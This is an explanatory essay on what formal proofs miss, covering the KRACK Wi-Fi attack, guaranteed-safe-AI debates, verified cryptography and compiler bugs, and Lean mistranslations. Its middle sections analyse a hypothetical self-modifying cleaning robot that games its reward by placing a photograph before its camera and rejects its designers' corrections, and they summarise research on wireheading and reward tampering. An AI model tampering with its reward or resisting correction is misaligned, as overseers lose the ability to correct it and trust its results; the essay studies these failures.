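When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router. In this handshake, each side confirms that the other holds the network's shared secret, and both work out a new session key for encrypting their traffic. Researchers proved that the session key stays secret and that the two parties are who they claim to be, and they published proof sketches for the core of the handshake in 2005. The encryption protocol had its own security proof. Vanhoef (2017) reports in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade, apart from guessing the password.

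In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found one that let them decrypt traffic without learning the key. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits computed from the session key and a packet number. The number goes up by one with each packet, so that no keystream is ever used twice. The attack makes the laptop start counting again:

1. The access point sends message 3. The laptop installs the session key, sets the packet number to its starting value and replies with message 4.
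2. An attacker positioned between the two blocks message 4. The laptop considers the handshake complete and begins to send encrypted data.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number.
5. Its next packets reuse the keystreams of earlier ones.

Suppose the laptop encrypts two messages, P₁ and P₂, with the same keystream S. Encryption uses XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The attacker sees C₁ = P₁ XOR S and C₂ = P₂ XOR S. If the attacker knows or can guess P₁, then C₁ XOR P₁ gives S, and C₂ XOR S gives P₂.

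Everything the researchers had proved about the handshake remained true. The session key stayed secret, and nobody could impersonate either party. Their model covered how the two sides derive the key but not when they install it, and installing it resets the packet number. Security proofs for this kind of encryption assume that no packet number occurs twice with the same key, which the handshake did not guarantee. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) note in *Release the Kraken* that both components had security proofs, but their interaction made the attack possible. Because the flaw was in the standard, some variant of the attack worked against every implementation of WPA2.

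The same kind of problem could arise inside a program that improves itself one component at a time. For each component, the other components are part of the environment. A proof that a new component is better may rely on the rest of the program behaving as it always has, even though no axiom or theorem guarantees that it will.

The standard's maintainers added a countermeasure, but Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed it within a year. They first let the victim install a new group key, which protects messages to all devices on the network, and then used messages from a power-saving feature to make the victim reinstall an older one. A security model would have to include that feature to capture the attack, which few people would have expected. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that formal modelling of the standard would help.

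Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes key installation, repeated messages and the sleep mode, and it allows an attacker to exploit reused packet numbers. Without countermeasures, the automated prover Tamarin finds the attacks. With certain countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, Tamarin proves that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both parties. The researchers had thus checked that their model reproduced a known failure, which is a sensible requirement for any world model, although it only helps with failures that somebody has already discovered.

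One worry is that a proof makes people stop looking for such failures. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by Galois, a company that works on formal methods, argues that a proof should discourage further work on what it covers, and that this is one of its benefits, but only if it is presented clearly enough for others to see what it leaves out. It also notes that Changhua He and John Mitchell had found a problem in an early version of WPA2, which led to a better specification. The formal work on the handshake had therefore prevented at least one flaw, even though it missed KRACK.

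### Guaranteed safe AI

A network standard runs to thousands of pages, but people wrote it and can read it. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar proofs for AI systems that act in the physical world, which comes with no such document. Their team includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and David Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

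- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The verifier may supply a strict proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable with more computing time. Unlike a target theorem, this guarantee concerns safety rather than improvement, but both depend on their world models in the same way.

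The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate them conservatively. An overapproximation includes everything that can happen and some things that cannot. A proof that holds for all of these also holds for what actually happens, so the model does not need to be precise. In the rewrite example, a designer who believes that q is between 0.85 and 0.95 might set M to cover everything from 0.8 to 1. The target theorem is still provable, and the result still holds if the designer's belief is somewhat wrong. But if the designer cannot rule out 0.7, M must cover that value too, and the theorem is no longer provable.

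Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also assume that the environment in use will resemble the one in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a fair example of the value of models, though engineers also had many collapses to learn from.

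Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that nobody can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees. To show what verification does achieve, Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal errors, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk.

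Living things are much harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers simulated a simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes, but a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson argues that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the whole body over years, with detailed data about its initial state. In 2024 scientists reported a map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

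Dickson had written that supporters expected proofs of a 0% failure rate, and they answered that they had claimed less than that. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may contain probabilities of harm, and that the aim is a risk that people can quantify. The definition supports this reading. The reply answers the charge of perfectionism but has the same limitation as Schmidhuber's reply about uncertainty. If a proof bounds the risk at one in a million, that number comes from the world model, and the real risk may be far higher if the model is wrong.

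A more effective reply is to prove a narrower claim. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that the actual proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require anyone to simulate a human body. The machine has to compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences and produce only what it has approved, and engineers can model that process. However, the narrower guarantee does not cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list.

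*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, answers the critics at length. The discussion that followed was largely about overapproximation. One critic called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations could be useful in practice, and another comment asked how anyone would construct one for human psychology. The safest model of a person's response to a persuasive AI system is that the person might do anything, but hardly any interesting safety property can be proved from it. Any narrower model has to exclude some responses, and psychology has no laws that would justify excluding them. An engineer can show that a bridge will hold without tracking every atom in it, so Dickson goes too far in suggesting that guarantees need precise simulation. But for minds and living bodies, nobody has yet shown how to find bounds that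 are both true and narrow enough to be useful.

The guarantee is conditional, and monitoring can test the condition. The critic who used the word "risible" overlooked this. He or she approved of monitoring systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. In the rewrite example, counting inputs before the switch could show that only 60% are of kind K and so block a rewrite that would be beneficial according to the axioms. Monitoring after the switch is less effective. Suppose that no inputs are of kind K, that the machine detects this after running the new code for 100 cycles, and that restoring the old code takes another 50. It ends with 90 + 800 = 890, which is better than the 855 it would have had by keeping the new code, but well short of the 1,000 it would have had without switching. Restoring the old code also requires having kept a copy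 of it.

In early 2025 the programme had funding from ARIA and others for a range of projects, but a supporter who defended it in the discussion conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. Supporters expected rapid progress in automated proof to change this. That progress came, most visibly in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it greatly strengthens the case that a verifier could handle large and complicated models. But Dickson had already accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with theorem proving, and thought the main difficulty was building the models and collecting the data for them, neither of which is needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

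## When the stated goal is not the intended one

Even with a perfect world model, a Gödel machine can prove that a rewrite is beneficial when the rewrite would be disastrous for the machine's designers. The target theorem compares two values of a utility function that the designers wrote. If that function doesn't measure what they intended, a valid proof shows only that the rewrite will lead to a higher value of the function.

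Engineers use "verification" for showing that a program meets its specification, and "validation" for showing that the specification matches what people intended. A proof can verify a program but can't validate its specification, because an intention is not a formula, so the checker has nothing to compare the specification with. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several programs share. Before proving it correct, an engineer has to decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that nothing corrupts the memory, or something else. Each choice leads to a different theorem, and if the engineer picks the wrong one, a valid proof of it won't show that the queue behaves as intended.

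### A photograph in front of the camera

Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two input bits are 11. In his example, only external inputs can change those bits. But the axiom applies regardless of why the outside source sends 11, and the machine's outputs may influence that source.

Suppose that a Gödel machine controls a cleaning robot, and that a camera on the wall sends 11 in every cycle in which it sees a clean room. People keep making a mess, so the old code keeps the room clean a third of the time and earns 1 per cycle on average. Under the new code, the robot would spend 50 cycles, without earnings, fixing a photograph of the clean room in front of the lens. After that it would do nothing. With 1,000 cycles left:

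- Continuing yields 1,000 × 1 = 1,000.
- Switching yields 950 × 3 = 2,850.

The first total applies if further search finds nothing. If the searcher would later find the same trick, switching now is still better because waiting would only delay its use. The target theorem is true, and the machine can prove it if the axioms describe the camera accurately enough.

The other four conditions can all hold here. A more accurate world model makes the failure more likely. If the axioms falsely stated that the camera sends 11 only when the room is clean, the machine could not prove that the photograph would help. True axioms remove this accidental protection. Demanding a larger margin of improvement would not help much either, since the rewrite gains 1,850.

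Schmidhuber discusses a similar case. He writes that becoming dumb maximises reward in "certain uninteresting environments", for example when the task is to repeat one action that activates a pleasure centre. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He treats this as a feature of dull tasks, but the robot's task became dull only because of the photograph. Once the machine has deleted its proof searcher, it can no longer prove that any later change would be beneficial.

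### Why the machine keeps a wrong goal

Schmidhuber considers whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises big rewards without foundation. He correctly answers that it cannot, because it must first prove that the change is useful according to the present utility function. Suppose a new function assigned a value of one million to every cycle, whatever happened. The target theorem would still count the rewards under the old function. A robot with the new function would have no reason to clean, so the camera would rarely send 11 and the total would fall below 1,000. A sound formal system therefore cannot prove that the change is beneficial.

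The same rule blocks repairs. Suppose the designers discover the photograph when 500 cycles remain, and offer the machine a better utility function that would make it take the photograph down and go back to cleaning. Under its current function, continuing is worth 500 × 3 = 1,500, and accepting the repair is worth at most 500. The machine rejects the repair for the same reason it rejected the bogus function. Even before the robot has touched the camera, it may be impossible to prove that the repair is beneficial, because the value of continuing includes whatever the searcher would find later, which might include the photograph.

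The designers could overwrite the software from outside. But if the world model includes that possibility, a rewrite that blocks them may also be provably beneficial.

### Results about agents that control their own reward

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to the brain's pleasure centres. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modelled it with a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. Their agents resemble AIXI and always choose the action with the highest expected utility.

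Suppose an agent maximises reward, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone.

- If it programs the box to report a reward of 1, it can expect at least P × 1.
- If it doesn't, it can expect at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1.

The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67% when r̄ = 0.5 and about 91% when r̄ = 0.9. It is below 100% whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so an agent that becomes sure enough of the box will use it. Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs will use it too. An agent that seeks knowledge will not use it consistently, because the box hides the environment it is trying to learn about. In a footnote, they add that the Gödel machine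 would not prevent the use of the box.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also describes the arguments as incomplete proofs. This matters little for the cleaning robot, because once the axioms cover the camera, comparing 2,850 with 1,000 is arithmetic.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved theorems about agents that can rewrite their own utility function. Their example is a chess program whose text interface has a bug, so that a certain command replaces the program's utility function with the constant 1. They compare two ways of judging the future:

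- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Issuing the command is optimal for it, because every later moment then gets the highest possible score.
- A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and takes into account how a change would affect its later behaviour. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it changes to will also act optimally by the original function. It will not issue the command, because its future self would then play worse chess.

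The target theorem makes a Gödel machine realistic in this sense, so the second result supports Schmidhuber's answer. But Everitt and colleagues note that this result doesn't cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone and tampers with the chessboard program to make it report wins. The robot does the same thing with the photograph. They also point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers got the initial utility function wrong and want to change it.

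These theorems concern ideal agents that always find the best policy. A Gödel machine also needs axioms about the camera and enough time to find the proof, so a weak one might keep cleaning for its whole lifetime. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that incentives to tamper matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. It would be unwise to rely on a lack of capability in a machine whose purpose is to become more capable.

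One remedy is to define utility over the state of the world instead of over the reward signal. *Model-based Utility Functions* takes this approach, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formally separates the true utility of a state from the reward that the agent observes. Schmidhuber's framework also allows it, because u can depend on the environment as well as on the machine. If utility is the number of cycles in which the room is actually clean, the photograph reduces it from about 333 to almost zero. The designers then have to define "clean" in terms of the environment's variables. If they define it as, for example, "no objects on the floor", throwing the children's toys out of the window would be provably beneficial.

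### A wrong constant in verified cryptography

Cryptography should be a much easier case, because published standards specify what each function must compute. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which has formally verified parts of libcrux. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and another could reset a message counter to zero, reusing numbers that must never repeat, like the packet numbers in the Wi-Fi attack. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code.

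One of these four was a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and saves space by compressing some of them to d bits. To decompress a value y, a program computes 3,329 × y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division always rounds down, so the program first has to add half the divisor, which is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664 instead. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the author had used it for both functions. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, from the company where Kobeissi works, gives these examples ("CE Labs" is Cryspen):

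| Bits (d) | Compressed value (y) | Result by the specification | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

For 1, 4, 5 or 10 bits, the specification gives the wrong result for every input. Symbolic Software says the same of 11 bits, but in that case 1,664 / 2,048 rounds down to 0, so at least an input of zero gives the right result. The same author introduced a second error at the same time in another specification file, leaving out a step that converts a polynomial from one representation back into another before adding.

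In both cases the running code was correct, so a complete proof that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the error. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build system was set to accept the module without checking its proofs, although the project's documentation listed it as fully verified. The wrong constant had been there since August 2024. This is a clear example of a wrong specification, but not of a valid proof that gave people false confidence in faulty code.

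A Gödel machine would be less likely to find such a mistake. Cryspen's programmers implemented the published standard, so their code could conflict with the faulty specification. A Gödel machine selects new code because the code scores well on the formal utility function, so the code will tend to fit the function's errors too.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had given the developers' side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Much of it concerns HACL*, an older library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source, and the library also has 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more commonly found errors in the stubs, such as in how they handled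 byte order on particular platforms. Two known specification errors is a very good record for so large a project. But the team had to change the code as well, which suggests that it had been proved to meet a specification that was wrong.

On 12 February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software's first disclosures, Bhargavan stressed in a post that libcrux was young and only partly verified. He acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified parts and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. All four errors in specification and proof code became public after that post. Symbolic Software disclosed the three ML-KEM errors in its reply. The fourth, a wrong specification of multiplication in the digital signature standard ML-DSA, followed on 17 February, according to the dates in Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026).

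The two companies were in open conflict by then, and Symbolic Software's posts are harsh, but the wrong constant is easy to confirm with a pocket calculator. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified cryptography of Amazon's cloud division and found the same types of failure in both. The two projects differed in how well the developers documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

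### Theorems that differ from their descriptions

Mathematicians who translate a theorem from a paper into Lean can also end up with a statement that differs from the one they intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard shows a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

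This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof, so anyone who tries to prove it will run into trouble. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately wrong step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible condition, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that translated graduate-level statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations, though only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

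A search for proofs therefore filters out statements that are too strong and lets through those that are too weak. A self-modifying machine whose utility function is too hard to satisfy proves nothing and stays as it is, but if the function is too easy to satisfy in some unintended way, the search may find that way.

Default values can also make the stated goal differ from the intended one. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a translation can use it to define a number that doesn't exist. Suppose designers wanted a machine to put off its first failure for as long as possible, and used this function to define utility as the smallest cycle number at which a failure occurs. A program that never fails would get 0, the worst possible score.

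Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many with Lean code. Buzzard writes in his Xena post that of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own description of the collection acknowledges different stages of verification. A reader would therefore be mistaken to assume that a paper with Lean code has a Lean proof of the result in its title.

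The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is about a different mismatch. The result says that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, and OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem checked in Lean is correct. They argue that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the written one, and give two examples:

- One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation. The written version needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input, and the closest Lean version needs m + 5. Lean therefore proves a slightly weaker lemma.
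- A bound on the effect of pressure in the written proof depends on one measure of the velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and the Lean proof reaches it by a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof cannot establish that the written proof is correct, though they make no claim about whether it is. They gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a wrong factorisation as its "proof", and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the right factorisation without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. If success only requires Lean to accept a proof of the theorem, an AI system can succeed by replacing a faulty argument with a good one.

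A written proof and its formal version normally differ somewhat. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares a paper containing 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements with its Lean version, which has at least 910 declarations. It concludes that whether two such proofs correspond is an empirical question. For a Gödel machine, proving the same target theorem by a different argument does no harm, because the rewrite is beneficial either way. The difference would matter if people approved rewrites after reading a written explanation, because they might be approving an argument that nobody had checked.

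### Testing a specification

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can settle every ambiguity in written mathematics. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still test a particular specification.

A good first test of a formal statement is to try to prove consequences that should follow from it. For example, decompressing zero should give zero, but an attempt to prove this from the ML-KEM specification would have failed immediately. A statement with a condition should also come with a proof that something satisfies the condition, a requirement that would have exposed the impossible 3ˣ = 5. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) mentions a metric called BPF that automatically tests a formal statement's consequences to measure how well it matches the original.

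Trying known cases is just as simple and catches many errors. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand, and mathematicians reviewed each one in depth. The team then had AI models audit the statements and suggested that they try to prove or disprove special cases. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. For example, one theorem failed when a certain quantity was 1, because its logarithm is then 0. The team fixed the errors before release, and nobody has found another since. By 2 October 2026, others had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the theorems.

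Expert review had thus missed errors in more than a fifth of the statements. Larger collections have the same problem. According to Browning and colleagues, the FormalConjectures collection has 3,604 statements, and its maintainers have merged 511 fixes for mistranslations.

Two people can also write the specification independently from the same source, then try to prove the versions equivalent. If they can't, they look for an input on which the versions differ. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* describes a metric, BEq+, that compares a machine-written statement with a reference version. For decompression, comparing the specification with almost any correct implementation on a single input would have been enough. The method is weaker when both writers rely on a faulty source. Two faithful translations of the seven faulty *Annals* theorems would have agreed, and both would have been false.

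A proof of a theorem can be evidence that its formal statement is correct. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list, because a wrong definition would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. The same reasoning doesn't apply to target theorems, which are often easier to prove when the utility function is wrong.

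People still need to read the results. The system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) sometimes produced valid proofs of statements weaker than the intended ones, and its designers relied on human reviewers to catch this. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. They report that a Lean user who examined one of the books found no accurate statements among those it was meant to cover. The later audits by Browning and colleagues were far more successful, and people reviewed every finding.

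All of these tests would help with the cleaning robot. Its designers could try to prove that reward rises only while the room is clean, and the attempt would fail if the world model allowed for a covered lens. They could measure cleanliness in a second way, for example with sensors in the floor, and require each rewrite to be provably better by both measures. A rewrite that relied on the photograph would then fail, but one that fooled both measures would pass. They could also run the proof searcher with switching disabled and look at the rewrites with the highest provable utility. The photograph rewrite would probably be near the top, and the designers could see what was wrong with it without understanding the proof.

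## When the program that runs is not the program that was proved

A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of it. In Schmidhuber's design, the model stays close to the machine because the axioms describe the individual bits in storage and the effect of each instruction. Proofs at that level are long, so people who verify software usually reason about source code, the text that programmers write, and rely on other programs to translate it into instructions for the processor. If the translation is wrong, the theorem is still true of the model but may be false of the machine.

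Even simple arithmetic can differ between the program that was proved and the program that runs. In ordinary mathematics, n + 24 is greater than n for every whole number n. A processor that stores numbers in 64 bits cannot store anything above 2⁶⁴ − 1, so it starts again at 0 when it passes that limit. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the processor calculates n + 24 as 23.

### From the model to the machine

A verified program usually goes through these steps before it does anything:

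1. **Translation.** Software translates the program into the language of the proof assistant, or out of it into an ordinary programming language.
2. **Compilation.** A compiler turns source code into assembly code, a readable form of the processor's instructions, and usually rearranges it to run faster.
3. **Assembling and linking.** Further tools turn the assembly code into binary code and join it to code from other sources.
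4. **Start-up.** The computer copies the binary into memory and puts everything into the initial state that the proof assumes.
5. **Runtime library.** While the program runs, it relies on ready-made code for tasks such as reserving memory and reading files.

A self-modifying program also has to write the new code into its own memory and transfer control to it. The Gödel machine runs whatever code switchprog contains at cycle t₁, so the proof has to show that nothing changes that code before then. Real processors keep copies of recently used instructions in a cache, a small, fast memory. On many ARM processors, these copies do not update automatically when a program writes new code to main memory, so a program that doesn't clear the cache may jump to the right address and execute the old instructions.

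An error in any of these steps can cancel a proved gain. Suppose again that switching should yield 1,045 and continuing 1,000, but a compiler bug makes the new code earn nothing in one cycle out of ten. Switching then yields only 940.5. It is worse than continuing if the bug affects more than about 4% of cycles.

### Two bugs that a correct theorem did not cover

lean-zip is the Lean version of the compression library zlib, with its theorem that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack it, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs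 and watching for failures. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs.

One was a buffer overflow in Lean's C++ runtime library. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file can specify a compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, which makes n + 24 overflow to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and writes the file's data past the end of them. When Gopinathan published, the bug affected every released version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

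The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code requests as much memory as the size listed in the file, without comparing that number with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file that lists a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashes the program, which security researchers call a denial of service.

The theorem is about two functions, one that compresses and one that decompresses. Nothing was proved about the archive reader. A proof about byte arrays also cannot show that the runtime reserves too little memory for one, because in Lean's logic a byte array is just a sequence of bytes and needs no memory. A proof covers only the code that its statement concerns, and it assumes that basic operations such as reading a file work as the model describes.

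Both attacks used the same unchecked number. To prove that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, its programmers would have had to add a check. That check would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, but the runtime bug would have remained for other Lean programs. The absence of memory errors is very good evidence for Lean as a language, but weaker evidence for the value of this theorem, because the archive reader, which the theorem doesn't cover, had no memory errors of its own either.

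### Testing compilers with random programs

There is much more evidence about compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The C standard leaves the meaning of some programs undefined, so Csmith generates only programs with a single correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

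"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, the version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a C compiler that its developers wrote and verified largely in Rocq. Its theorem covers C programs whose behaviour the standard defines. If CompCert compiles such a program successfully, the assembly code behaves as the source code should.

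| Compiler | Verified? | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | No | 79 bugs |
| LLVM | No | 202 bugs |
| CompCert | Largely | 6 bugs in the unverified front end, 2 from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, and a few crashes |

The front end reads the C code and prepares it for the verified part. One of its bugs made a comparison of −1 with 1 give the wrong answer. The two PowerPC bugs produced instructions containing numbers such as −44,432, which do not fit in the 16 bits available. The formal model of the processor did not include this limit, so the proof did not rule out the error. The assembler rejected the instructions, as CompCert's developers had expected.

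Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler, where most optimisation happens, but none in CompCert's. After the first bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover the conversions that had gone wrong. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. CompCert does fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which leaves less to go wrong. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because they found 2 wrong-code bugs in GCC and 9 in LLVM even with optimisation turned off.

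They also warn that people who write unusual code, or generate code automatically, can run into compiler bugs quite often. A self-modifying program is likely to do both.

### What CompCert still trusts

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what must be correct for CompCert's theorem to hold in practice. This includes Rocq's proof checker, the translation from Rocq into the programming language OCaml, the OCaml compiler, parts of the front end, and the formal definitions of C and of each processor's assembly language. It also includes the unverified code that writes out the final assembly instructions, the assembler and linker, and the conventions for calling code from other compilers.

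None of the bugs Monniaux and Boulmé found were in the verified parts of CompCert. Most were in the last stage, which expands and writes out assembly instructions. In one variant of CompCert, this stage wrote "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. The compiler rarely uses that instruction, so nobody noticed the bug until tests with random programs exposed it. Another bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, produced wrong programs without warning on four families of processors. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by the translation into OCaml or by axioms about external code, although academics have given these a lot of attention. They recommend testing the last stage systematically.

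Some errors in the formal specification were harmless only because CompCert did not yet have a certain optimisation. The specification left out some of the registers (the processor's small storage locations) that certain instructions overwrite. One of these registers holds the return address, which is where the program should continue when a function finishes. The omission did no harm because CompCert saved the return address elsewhere first, but a common optimisation skips this step in functions that call no other functions. If someone had added that optimisation for 64-bit ARM or RISC-V processors, CompCert could have produced wrong code even though all the proofs still succeeded.

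A self-improving program would look for optimisations like this one. The old code's years of reliable operation would be little evidence that such an optimisation was safe, because the old code never depended on the false part of the specification.

### How seL4 removed the compiler from its assumptions

The seL4 microkernel shows how a project can reduce such a list. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved the C code correct on the assumption that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. The seL4 project now lists these assumptions:

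| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | The hand-written parts, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The assembly code manages the caches correctly, and this does not affect the kernel's behaviour |
| Start-up code | It loads the kernel correctly and puts it into the right initial state |
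| Virtual memory | The team has found all the conditions needed for the kernel's own memory to behave normally |
| Other devices | No device with direct access to memory misbehaves, for example by overwriting the kernel |
| Side channels | The model includes every way in which information can leak (needed only for the proof of confidentiality) |

The project acknowledges that the last assumption is false. For instance, the confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks, so it guarantees confidentiality only for the channels in the model.

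For processors that support binary verification, the compiler and linker are no longer on the list. GCC still compiles the kernel, but an automatic tool then proves that the resulting binary does what the C code does. A bug in GCC matters only if it changes the kernel's behaviour, and in that case the proof should fail.

Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, objects to the seemingly simpler option of using CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé quote him as saying that CompCert's proof uses a different logic and may rest on different assumptions about what C means. Two correct proofs cannot be combined if they rest on different definitions of the language that connects them, just as the two security proofs for Wi-Fi did not together guarantee a secure network.

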